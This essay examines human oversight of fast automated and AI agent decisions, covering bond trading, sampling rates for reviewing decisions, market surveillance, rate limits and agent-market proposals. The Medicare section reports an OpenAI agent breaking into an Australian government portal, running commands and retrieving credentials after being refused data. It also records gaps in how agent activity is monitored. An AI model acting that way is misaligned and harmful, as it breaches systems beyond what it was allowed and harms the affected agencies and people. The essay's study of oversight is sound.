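The bond investors in Barnes's account describe relying on dealers they trust. Dealers publish notices of bonds they want to buy or sell, known as axes, but some prove unreliable when an investor responds, so a trader cautiously sounds out a dealer he knows. Shaun Copeman of the fund manager Federated Hermes adds that when the bond he wants is scarce, a conversation can turn to related bonds, which he says is not easy to do on a platform. One of the study's co-authors told the University at Buffalo that brokers on the NYSE floor improve results partly because clients let them use their judgement.

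JPMorgan's Chi Nzelu compares the bank's traders to pilots monitoring an automated aircraft, which describes a human on the loop. The bank could be held responsible for its trades without one. Knight Capital was also held responsible for trades its software made.

### Slowness that investors choose

One way to tell useful slowness from the merely tolerated kind is to see who keeps it when a faster method becomes available.

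Mark Clegg of Allspring Global Investments told Treasury & Risk that he completed a $600 million portfolio trade in less than an hour in March 2026. A few years earlier, it would have taken days of calls because dealers had to be reached one by one, which software has made unnecessary.

The electronic share of investment-grade trading in the US and EU is 5 to 10 percentage points higher at lunchtime and during holidays, when human traders are away, according to The DESK's *Insights & Analysis: Technology upends traditional credit trading liquidity patterns, Barclays says*. This suggests that some trades people usually handle can also be done electronically. However, investors may also hold back their hardest trades until the traders return, which would raise the electronic share without moving any trades to software.

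Investors slow down more deliberately when a block is hard to sell. Barnes notes that speed matters less in bonds than in shares because prices move more slowly. If everyone is selling the same bond, Dan Dewar of the fund company Invesco asks the fund's manager to decide whether to wait or trade now. This review is a real check because the manager can delay the trade.

Block trading comes close to refuting the strong claim that human review is unworkable when the other side acts at machine speed. Dealers' algorithms can quote instantly, yet many investors still let a person decide, without obviously losing money by it. But the share of blocks that people handle has fallen from 93% to 65%, so block trading may not remain a counterexample.

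Grant Nachman of Shorecliff Asset Management says in Bloomberg's *AI Debt Spree Is Fueling a Credit Trading Frenzy* (2026) that investors who trade by voice are better placed to get research, market news and allocations of new bonds. An investor might therefore phone a dealer even if software offered the same price. If dealers rewarded electronic trading equally, investors would lose that reason to call, and no one's review of trades would get worse.

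### What AI agents have taken over so far

Most of the shift in block trading comes from pricing algorithms, which banks used before conversational language models existed. The newer AI tools mainly handle the work around the negotiation. In April, the bond trading platform Trumid (2026) launched a tool that uses a language model to turn a client conversation into a completed trade ticket within seconds, while people still negotiate the trade. The tool processed about $1 billion a day that month, or a tenth of Trumid's volume. Trumid also says 85% of eligible items in its electronic requests for quotes went through "no touch", but eligible items are the trades that suit automation.

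MarketAxess is trying to bring more of the conversation between traders and dealers onto its platform. It is testing a score for how reliable each dealer's axes are, and its head of product wants electronic methods that feel more like a private talk with a known counterparty. Such a score could replace part of what a trader learns over years of calls. In advertising, the Ad Context Protocol already lets agents agree terms with publishers, but its existence is little evidence of how much money moves that way.

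Faster agents may not take over the hardest trades. Being able to contact 500 dealers in a second does not help an agent sell a block if the seller wants only two of them to know. To have an advantage, the agent would have to bargain better than a person or keep the order more secret. The seller might reasonably doubt its secrecy if it ran on a service that also acted for dealers.

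## Checking machine decisions after the fact

People still arrange some large trades, but most automated deals close before anyone could read them. People can set limits beforehand or review the results afterward. A later review is worthwhile only if it can recover a loss or prevent another.

### Four working parts

Oversight after the fact needs four things:

1. A complete record of what the system did, when, and on what information.
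2. A rule for choosing which records a person examines.
3. A person with the authority and the means to stop the system.
4. A way to undo the harm.

Several of the earlier cases lacked one of these. Many advertisers had log files that nobody read. Knight Capital's staff saw a position growing but had no procedure for disconnecting the faulty software.

A record is complete only if it covers what the system decided not to do. If a lender keeps files on the loans it granted and deletes the rest, an auditor can't find the good applicants its software refused. The record also needs the information the system had when it made each decision. If software sets a kettle's price based on a rival's, a reviewer needs the rival's price at each moment to tell whether the software followed its rule. For purchases, signed mandates preserve the user's conditions.

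Reviewers must find an error and act on it while the decision can still be reversed. If a buyer can cancel within 14 days, a monthly audit comes too late to cancel about half the purchases.

### How many decisions to read

Suppose a share *p* of decisions is wrong, and a reviewer reads *n* of them at random. Each has a chance of 1 − *p* of being right, so the chance of seeing at least one error is

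1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the reviewer has to read

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Decisions to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer has to read about 3,000 decisions. At a minute each, that takes 50 hours and costs $1,500 at $30 an hour. The number of decisions to read is about the same whether the system made 100,000 or 100 million, which is the main advantage of sampling over approving each decision.

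The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who notices only half of them has to read 6,000 records. A tired reviewer who notices 13.6%, like the testers who approved dangerous commands, would have to read about 22,000.

A system can also make many errors even when a sample of its decisions contains none. After checking 3,000 records without finding an error, a reviewer can be fairly confident that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is wrong. If the system makes a million decisions a day, up to 1,000 of them could still be wrong.

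Reviewers can read fewer records if they choose them by risk. In the earlier example, software flagged a tenth of the deals, and that tenth contained 80% of the bad ones. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong overall, eight in 1,000 are wrong among the flagged ones, and a reviewer needs to read only 373 of those to find an error. Among the rest, one decision in 4,500 is wrong, and finding an error would take about 13,500 records.

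Some unflagged records still need review, because people write flagging rules for errors they already expect. A reviewer who adds 500 random unflagged records a day would have a 95% chance of seeing an error the rules missed within 27 days. Very large decisions need a separate rule, such as reading every payment over $100,000, because a random sample of 3,000 from a million records has only a 0.3% chance of including any particular payment.

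The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, where software flagged roughly 100,000 records a week and people read about 50. For a random sample of 50 to have a 95% chance of including a harmful record, about 6% of the flagged records would have to be harmful. If one in 1,000 were harmful, the chance would be about 5%.

### What an error costs before anyone notices

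An error that keeps recurring does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed:

harm = rate of action × share bad × loss each × detection time

Suppose a fault in a shop's refund procedure sends 1% of refunds to people who returned nothing. Each wrong refund costs $40, and someone notices the fault after three days. The table compares a clerk with software, both working around the clock.

| | Clerk | Software |
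|---|---|---|
| Refunds an hour | 6 | 600 |
| Loss an hour | $2.40 | $240 |
| Loss after 72 hours | $172.80 | $17,280 |
| Detection time that would keep the loss to $172.80 | 72 hours | 43 minutes |

The software works 100 times as fast, so someone has to notice the fault 100 times as soon to keep the loss the same. The loss also continues until somebody stops the software, so if it takes two hours to find a person allowed to switch it off, the shop loses another $480.

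Sampling can shorten the detection time. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen refunds an hour sees one in 12, so on average the shop pays 12 bad refunds, worth $480, by the time the reviewer reaches one. The average is the same however common the errors are. If only 0.1% of refunds were bad, the reviewer would take ten times as long to find one, but the shop would lose money at a tenth of the rate.

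The average loss before an error is detected depends on the share of decisions that somebody reads. If the software sped up to 6,000 refunds an hour and the shop kept one reviewer, that loss would rise to $4,800. A sample of 3,000 decisions is enough to test for an error rate at any volume, but a firm that wants to cap its losses has to review more decisions as its software speeds up, so sampling only partly solves the shortage of reviewers.

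Flagging helps more here than extra staff. If software flags 60 of the 600 refunds, and those contain 80% of the bad ones, the reviewer can read 50 of the 60. The shop then pays an average of 1.5 bad refunds, or $60, by the time the reviewer sees one. This assumes that the reviewer reads refunds as they happen and recognises a single bad one as a sign of a wider fault.

### Surveillance of share trading

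Securities markets have the most developed system for checking machine decisions after the fact. In May 2010, the prices of many US shares collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish their final report, partly because the records were scattered among exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail.

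Under the 2012 rule, brokers and exchanges had to report every order, change, cancellation and resulting trade. The reports had to identify the customer behind the order and arrive by 8 a.m. the next trading day. Firms also had to keep their clocks synchronised, because investigators can't tell who acted first if the clocks differ.

The design allows regulators to compare records from different parties. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both report it, so a missing or altered entry from one conflicts with the entry from the other. Surveillance software can then search all the records for suspicious patterns, such as a trader repeatedly placing and canceling large orders to move the price, and people investigate the matches.

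Exchanges can undo some of the harm by cancelling trades made at clearly wrong prices. After the 2010 flash crash, they cancelled trades made more than 60% away from the price just before the crash. Regulators can fine firms later, which may deter others even when it does not help the trader who lost money.

A report the next morning comes too late to stop a fast failure. Knight Capital's failure was over by about 10:15 a.m., so an 8 a.m. report would have come almost 22 hours later. The audit trail helps to explain and punish misconduct, but protection during trading depends on automatic thresholds like those that Knight had failed to connect.

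### Singapore's framework for AI agents

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework with banks and technology companies called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the framework's premise is that AI agents act too fast for people to intervene in practice, so firms need real-time safeguards. Fintech News Singapore reports that it covers agents that can act by themselves, for example by making payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit.

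Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes a framework that covers what an agent is authorised to do, how software assesses each proposed action before it takes effect, and which records the firm keeps. Those records should help the firm review outcomes, establish who is accountable and put things right.

Suppose a bank lets an agent pay supplier invoices of up to $10,000. Three invoices for $4,000 arrive, and each tests a different safeguard.

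| Invoice | What happens |
|---|---|
| From a regular supplier, to its usual account | The agent pays it and the system records the decision |
| From a regular supplier, to an account that changed yesterday | The check before payment sends it to a person |
| A duplicate of last month's invoice under a new number | The agent pays it, and an auditor can find it later |

The duplicate gets through because each invoice looks normal alone. An auditor who sorts a month's payments by supplier and amount would see it at once, and the bank could ask for the money back.

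Fintech News Singapore says that firms record decisions before the agent acts on them. This is useful because the record exists even if the agent fails halfway through the action.

SAFR puts the weak form of the claim into a procedure that sets limits in advance, refers exceptions to people and keeps records for later review. It is too new to judge by results. Banks don't have to adopt it, and Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

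The framework also leaves firms with the problem of correcting their own rules quickly. Pan writes in The Business Times that he asked an executive of an international bank whether it could adjust an agent's limits immediately when circumstances change. The executive found the question hard and said it would take more study. Pan writes that agents act at machine speed while the policies governing them still change at human speed. In the refund example, the shop loses another $240 for each hour it spends rewriting the rule, unless it switches the software off first.

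### Bargains that nobody noticed were worse

Anthropic's marketplace had an unusually good record for later review. The agents haggled in writing on Slack, and participants saw the results of all four runs before rating them. Even so, people whose agent ran on the weaker model, Haiku, generally did not notice that they had done worse.

Anthropic measured the disadvantage of having a weaker agent using 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs. Agents on the stronger model, Opus, sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, compared with a median price of only $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

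In the two mixed runs, 28 participants had Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. If each participant had chosen by tossing a coin, at least 17 would have picked Opus about one time in six.

Reading more deals would not have helped these participants, because paying $14 for something worth about $12 is not an obvious error. Anthropic could detect the loss only because it had sold the same goods several times with different agents and could compare the results, which no ordinary buyer can do.

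A buyer who wanted to discover the gap alone would need many more deals. Suppose the prices of comparable goods have a standard deviation of $10. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $2.50 gives

16 × 10² / 2.5² = 256 deals with each agent

The 186 deals in the real run, each with a buyer and a seller, come to about five per participant.

Businesses could lose more by missing the same kind of error. Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* suggests that a merchant may not immediately notice that its purchasing agent consistently pays suppliers slightly too much. If the agent overpaid by $2.45 on each of 10,000 purchases a month, the merchant would lose $24,500 a month.

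A merchant of that size makes enough deals to find out. It could send a random tenth of its purchases through a different agent, which would produce 256 comparisons in about eight days if the goods were similar enough. It probably couldn't recover the earlier overpayments, since the suppliers had done nothing wrong, but it could replace the agent.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes one task, researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a portal of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands on the server without an account or password.

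Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. Dates and times are Australian, so the breach is dated 19 June, which was 18 June in the US.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
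| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia, which runs the portal, sees the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Most of the delay came from OpenAI. It had records of the run, but reviewed them only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It then took 29 days to tell Services Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said it had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information.

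Services Australia had not detected the breach itself. Kwon agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Finding this breach by random sampling would have been impractical. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If 1,000 out of 2 billion runs had involved a break-in, staff would have had to read about 6 million randomly chosen runs for a 95% chance of seeing a break-in. At a minute each, that would take 100,000 hours. OpenAI instead used AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day. It has informed over 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents did things their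 users had not intended.

The company has since tried to detect breaches sooner. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that extra monitoring now lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. Kwon told the inquiry in October that these changes had let OpenAI notify the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish report that draws on the BBC. If that is typical, warnings now come about 40 times sooner than in the Medicare case, which took 83 days.

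### Where checking afterwards fails

Checking afterwards can't prevent the first irreversible act, however quickly someone detects it. Taking the Medicare portal offline closed the hole but did not undo the copying of files. A firm that could not accept even one such loss, such as the deletion of its only copy of a database, has to check before the act. It can sometimes make the act reversible instead, for instance by hiding deleted files for 30 days before erasing them, so that someone has time to notice.

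Other harms don't appear in the records a reviewer checks. The buyers in Anthropic's marketplace had complete records but could not see the better prices they had missed. A lender's records likewise can't show whether the people its software refused would have repaid. The lender could find out by granting loans to a small random share of those people, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

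The last weakness arises when only the acting side keeps records, or when the other side doesn't examine its own. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. A government briefing on 18 September repeated this. But according to IT-Online's account of a later OpenAI statement, the model did retrieve credentials. Services Australia had begun checking its own logs against OpenAI's account only after learning from the email where to look.

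Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, gave the same inquiry a more reassuring answer, saying the company had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. The inquiry largely had to take his word for it because the records are Anthropic's own.

Reid and colleagues explain why such gaps are hard for one organisation to close. They distinguish systems governed by a single organisation, shared systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The available controls depend on the setting. Common rules in US share trading require both the broker and the exchange to report an order. OpenAI's agent reached Services Australia over the open internet, where no such rule applied.

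Albanese said on 10 November that Australia plans to require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

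A duty to report could shorten the 29 days OpenAI waited after finding the breach, but not the 54 days before it found it. In October, the parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. That might shorten both periods, but only if the experts could search the records themselves. Services Australia could also monitor its own server more closely. Kwon called the break-in "not super-sophisticated", so an alarm for unexpected commands might have detected it on the first morning, whatever OpenAI chose to report.

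## Rate limits and speed caps

Software that pays refunds 100 times as fast as a clerk also loses money 100 times as fast when something goes wrong. A shop can try to notice faults sooner, or it can slow the software until people can keep up. Rate limits, which engineers have long used to keep traffic from overloading servers, can also keep refunds from overloading a reviewer.

### How a rate limit works

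The simplest rate limit counts actions in a fixed period, such as 60 an hour, but software can take 60 actions at 9:59 and another 60 at 10:00, when the count resets. Many services avoid this with a token bucket, a counter that gains tokens at a steady rate, up to a maximum, and loses one with each action. When none are left, the limiter refuses further actions or holds them until new tokens arrive.

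Suppose a company's purchasing agent can hold up to 20 tokens (the bucket size) and gains one a minute (the refill rate). After an idle night, it tries to place 50 orders at once.

| Time | What happens | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 20 orders go through and the limiter refuses 30 | 0 |
| 9:01 | The agent tries again and one more order goes through | 0 |
| 9:30 | The last of the 50 orders goes through | 0 |
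| 9:50 | The agent has placed no more orders, so the bucket is full again | 20 |

In any period, the agent can place at most

bucket size + refill rate × length of the period

A token bucket that holds 20 orders and refills at one per minute allows up to 80 orders in the first hour and 1,460 in the first day. If every order were bad and lost $200, a fault would cost $4,000 at once and $200 a minute after that. A smaller bucket reduces the initial loss, and a slower refill reduces the continuing loss.

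AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* describes how Amazon's cloud business applies this method. Excess requests get error code 429, "Too Many Requests", and the client's software can try again later. The standard limit for each customer account in a region is 10,000 requests a second, with a bucket of 5,000. These limits protect computers and are too high for a person to review each request. At a minute per request, reading one second's worth would take 167 hours. AWS also treats the limits as targets and warns that traffic can exceed them. A company that relies on a cap to prevent losses therefore needs software that refuses an action whenever it can't confirm that a token is available.

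### Matching the cap to the reviewers

A reviewer who needs *s* seconds for each item can handle 3,600 / *s* items an hour. A firm therefore has to keep to

actions needing review per hour ≤ reviewers × 3,600 / *s*

Three reviewers who take 90 seconds an item can handle 120 an hour. If a tenth of an agent's actions need review, the agent can take 1,200 actions an hour, so the firm can set the refill rate at 20 tokens a minute.

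A firm that runs right at this limit will still build up a queue, because items arrive unevenly. The queue formula, *W* = *s* / (1 − ρ), gives the highest load that keeps the average turnaround at *W*:

ρ = 1 − *s* / *W*

If one reviewer takes a minute per item, they can receive at most 48 items an hour, or 80% of their capacity, for turnaround to average five minutes.

The result depends on an honest value for *s*. At Cigna's 1.2 seconds a case, the formula would allow each doctor 3,000 cases an hour. Fatigue also matters. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused dangerous commands much less often after 50 requests, and a reviewer who handles 48 items an hour reaches that number in little more than an hour. A firm would need to limit each reviewer's session as well as the agent.

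A firm can instead cap the number of unreviewed items, as curl does by allowing each contributor two open patches. If the reviewer is away for an hour, an agent with a fixed rate of 48 items an hour adds 48 to the queue, while an agent that may have only five items waiting stops at five.

Neither method determines which actions need review. Wang and Saxena list this as an open problem and suggest irreversible, large or unfamiliar actions as candidates. They also ask how much time each review needs and how to keep reviewers alert when nearly everything they see is correct.

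### Caps on one firm and caps on a market

A firm that slows its own agent may lose business to a rival that has no cap. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that if safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run, it may lose out to agents without them. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but concede that costs and risks are hard to estimate in advance for complex tasks.

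Reid and colleagues similarly argue that when organisations share a resource, such as a pool of credits for an online service, one whose agents hold back soon loses out to others whose agents do not. They cite a simulation in which groups of language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution. In most rounds, models with neutral instructions used up the resource quickly, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy. They conclude that voluntary restraint does not work and that whoever sets the shared rules has to enforce the limits.

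A maintainer's inbox is a shared resource of this kind, since each sender gains by submitting more and everyone's wait gets longer.

A cap that covers every competitor removes the disadvantage of slowing down, much as merger waiting periods do. A firm that caps only its own speed also loses little when no competitor is trying to act first, for example when an agent reconciles last month's accounts.

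### What exchanges have tried

Securities exchanges have tried shared caps for longer than most markets, mainly because of the races between traders for stale quotes.

| Device | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed bump | Delays messages on their way to the exchange | 350 microseconds at IEX |
| Frequent batch auction | Collects orders and matches them together at one price | Every tenth of a second, as proposed in 2015 |
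| Order-to-trade limit | Charges traders who send many orders for each trade | Over 70 orders a trade in Oslo |
| Trading halt | Stops trading after a sharp price move | Five minutes for a single US share |

IEX, a US exchange since 2016, has a speed bump, a long coil of optical cable that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. IEX's own system reprices certain orders, whose prices follow the wider market, without the delay, so their prices can change before a faster trader reaches them. Without this exception, the delay would not change who wins a race, because the order to take a stale quote and the message to withdraw it would both arrive 350 microseconds late.

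A 2018 study by Edwin Hu of IEX's change from a private trading venue to an exchange found some improvement in market quality and no sign of harm. In Canada, the TSX Alpha exchange introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015 but let some orders that post new quotes skip it. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found that this benefited the firms posting quotes there, while trading conditions across the whole market worsened. A delay's design, including who may skip it, seems to matter more than its length. IEX's delay reduces the reward for speed but doesn't give anyone time to review an order, because a person's reaction time is about 700 times longer.

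Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change, batch auctions, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They studied two investments that track the same index of US shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Fast traders could profit from brief price differences between the two. The typical difference lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit per trade hardly changed, so firms kept spending on speed.

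Under one proposal, an exchange would run an auction at short intervals, for example every tenth of a second (100,000 microseconds). Suppose a fast trader reacts to news 100 microseconds sooner than a market maker. In continuous trading, the fast trader wins every race for the market maker's stale quote. With the auction, the market maker can usually withdraw the quote in time. It fails only if the news arrives so close to the auction that the fast trader can still act and the market maker cannot, which happens about one time in 1,000.

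Even then, the fast traders have to compete on price. In the earlier example, a market maker offered 1,000 shares at £10.01 and news raised their value to £10.10. If two traders each want all 1,000 shares, they bid against each other up to about £10.10, and the market maker loses almost nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to people. If a market held auctions every hour, a seller who needed five minutes to review a price after news would risk trading at the old price about 8% of the time, instead of every time. Buyers would wait half an hour on average.

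No major exchange appears to have given up continuous trading to test the proposal. Taiwan's stock exchange ran batch auctions every few seconds until it moved to continuous trading in March 2020. Some European venues run very short auctions, but alongside continuous markets where traders can still race. Aquilina and colleagues used race data, not a trial, to estimate the saving from a market without races.

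Order-to-trade limits target traders who send and cancel large numbers of orders. In 2012 the exchanges in Milan and Oslo began charging for high ratios of orders to trades. Friederich and Payne found that trading large Italian shares became harder after Milan's change. In Oslo, Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard found that traders reduced their ratios while market quality stayed about the same. They attributed the difference to Oslo's rule, which was designed to avoid penalising orders that help other traders. The EU has required trading venues to limit these ratios since 2018.

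A marketplace for AI agents could use a similar rule against agents that request 500 signed baskets for every purchase. The rule would have to allow for careful shoppers, who also compare many offers before they buy.

The crash of 6 May 2010 shows how a badly designed speed limit can fail. According to Reid and colleagues, the crash temporarily removed about $1 trillion from the value of US shares. US regulators' joint report that September traced its start to an investment firm that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm's software aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When fast traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose, so the software sold faster. Because the limit rose with other traders' activity, it did not cap the speed of selling.

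In 14 seconds, the fast traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading for five seconds. The price stopped falling and soon recovered. The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, but one event cannot prove it.

The market-wide halt in US share trading was not triggered that day because it required a 10% fall, and the main index fell about 9%. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7% and added five-minute pauses for individual shares. These longer pauses give people time to look for errors and decide whether to withdraw an order.

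Halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 the new rules paused trading in 471 US shares and funds a total of 1,278 times, which made it hard for traders to value funds that held the paused shares. China introduced halts for its whole share market in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days. One explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. Reid and colleagues would hide the exact triggers from agents so that the agents cannot game them, but investors on an exchange may want to know when they will be unable to sell.

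### Limits that AI developers offer

Developers offered several kinds of limits on AI agents in 2026, mostly to control costs. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists maximums of 4,000 to 13,000 requests a minute for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, depending on the customer's account tier. Monthly spending caps range from $500 to $200,000, and customers with custom terms have none. The company says the limits prevent unintended spending and share capacity fairly. If each request led to one action that took a minute to review, a customer at the lowest maximum would need 4,000 reviewers. Customers can set lower limits for each part of their business.

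Anthropic also offers a gateway through which a company can cap each developer's spending by day, week or month. Anthropic warns that without such caps, "one runaway agent fleet" could spend everything the company has committed. A cap for a group applies to each member separately, so a $100 daily cap on 50 contractors allows $5,000 a day in total. If the gateway can't reach its database of past spending, it lets requests through unless administrators have set it to refuse them.

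Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and time for a single run of an agent. Its example stops the agent after it spends $0.50, uses 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) or runs for ten minutes. Each limit is optional, and by default a run has none.

Caps on model spending offer only indirect protection, because the cost of running a model has little to do with the harm an agent can do. An agent may make a wrong payment of $8,400 using only a few cents of computation.

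A limit on how many agents run at once is closer to what a reviewer needs. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes such a setting for Codex, its coding agent. An OpenAI example allows six agents at a time and also limits how far agents can start further agents. If each of the six asked for approval every five minutes, one person would receive 72 requests an hour, more than they could handle at a minute each. With four agents, there would be 48.

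Agents that call other agents are harder to limit. Suppose one user's request makes an agent call five others, each of those calls four more, and each of those makes ten searches, for a total of 200 searches. A limit of 100 searches per user would block this job even if it were legitimate, and a limit of 1,000 would let a runaway process do considerable damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes ordinary rate limiters, which count requests per user, for this reason. It recommends a gateway between agents and their tools that can slow down runaway loops and trace each call through the chain.

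These documents explain how to set limits but provide no data on whether the limits lead people to review more.

### Limits that websites place on agents

A website can easily limit an agent that identifies itself. AWS, for example, lets the operator of an online service set a rate for each customer's access key. An agent that uses ordinary web pages, as a person would, is harder to recognise. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing whether a visitor acts faster than people usually do, and monitoring such visitors more closely or restricting what they can do. An agent could pass the test by slowing to human speed, so the test would in effect cap its speed, though its owner could then run many copies.

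Chan and colleagues also propose "agent channels", separate routes for agents to use a service. If a malicious message spread from agent to agent, the service could close the agent channel while people kept using the ordinary site.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a service could attract agents by setting looser rate limits on the agent channel than on the human one. This conflicts with the aim of keeping human review possible, because the agent channel, which is the easiest to supervise, would also be the fastest. A service could resolve this by letting agents search quickly but capping purchases and other consequential actions. Chan and colleagues think services may need to introduce agent channels soon, since agents are getting better at using websites designed for people.

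### Proposals for markets of agents

Reid and colleagues describe a market in which many consumers let agents choose their energy or insurance supplier. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, many agents may switch to it at once. The supplier then raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next supplier. To slow this cycle, Reid and colleagues propose a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. With a one-day delay, the supplier would see the wave of new customers coming, and a person could decide how to respond.

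Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers for markets where agents trade with each other. If transactions suddenly sped up, the system would first raise fees or limit the fastest agents. In serious cases, it would pause all non-essential activity until the problem had been analyzed, classified and, if necessary, contained.

They also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, to discourage floods of offers and messages. At a tenth of a cent each, an agent that sent 20 messages to agree on a price would pay two cents, while one that sent a million would pay $1,000. They acknowledge that the tax has risks and drawbacks.

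Another option is to speed up oversight instead of slowing agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, argues that agents may do harm on a different scale because they can take so many actions in a short time. It therefore proposes layered oversight "operating at machine speed", in which AI agents are the first to judge other agents. This avoids the competitive penalty of waiting for a person, but makes people depend on software to choose which cases they see.

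Nobody appears to have published a trial of a speed cap shared by AI agents from competing firms. Tomašev and colleagues say that market designs of this kind still need prototypes, starting with narrow uses. Wang and Saxena note that no study has measured how trading agents' errors spread to the wider market. The closest evidence is their simulation, in which prices fell less when agents made decisions less often. The simulation had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would have used the extra time.

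### Objections and replies

A cap slows good decisions along with bad ones, and how much this matters depends on what the speed achieves. Buying concert tickets a second sooner only decides who gets the seats, so delaying all buyers equally loses little. Restoring a failed hospital system a minute sooner has a real benefit. A firm can also raise its cap by hiring more reviewers. In the example with three reviewers, each additional reviewer allows 400 more actions an hour, which costs 7.5 cents an action if the reviewer is paid $30 an hour.

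One owner can use many identities, so a limit of 60 actions an hour for each account becomes 6,000 for someone with 100 accounts. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by setting limits for a whole organisation. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent in a market, including agents created by other agents, to have an identity linked to a verified legal owner. They also propose deposits that an agent forfeits if it behaves badly. With a $50 deposit for each identity, 100 accounts would tie up $5,000, which would stop casual spammers but not a well-funded attacker.

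Identity checks also reduce privacy. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted party could hold the owner's name and release it only when necessary, such as for legal action. A market could instead cap total traffic, which nobody can evade by opening more accounts, but honest users would have to wait in the same queue as those sending excessive traffic.

A single action can do serious harm, even at a slow pace. A rate limit that counts actions treats a $10 payment and a $10 million payment alike, and it would not stop an agent from deleting the only copy of a database. The software that set off the 2010 flash crash was carrying out a single decision to sell.

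A token bucket can account for size by requiring more tokens for larger actions. Suppose a payment uses one token for every $100, and the bucket holds 50. A $10,000 payment needs 100 tokens, more than the bucket can hold, so it always has to go to a person. This doesn't help with harm that can't be measured in dollars, such as a leaked medical record, so some actions need a checkpoint however rarely they occur.

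Somebody has to enforce a shared cap. An exchange can do this because every order passes through it and its members agree to its rules, but it may not want to. Budish, Lee and Shim argue that exchanges have little reason to adopt a design that makes speed less valuable, because they earn money by selling fast connections and data. A regulator can impose the rule on all exchanges, as the EU did with order-to-trade limits.

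Marketplaces for AI agents could enforce caps in the same way, but a marketplace that did so alone might lose sellers to one that didn't. Reid and colleagues see no central authority that could set such a rule on the open internet. Card networks may be better placed, since purchases from many competing shops pass through them, and the software that checks a payment could also count or delay payments. But agents could bypass the card networks by paying each other in stablecoins.
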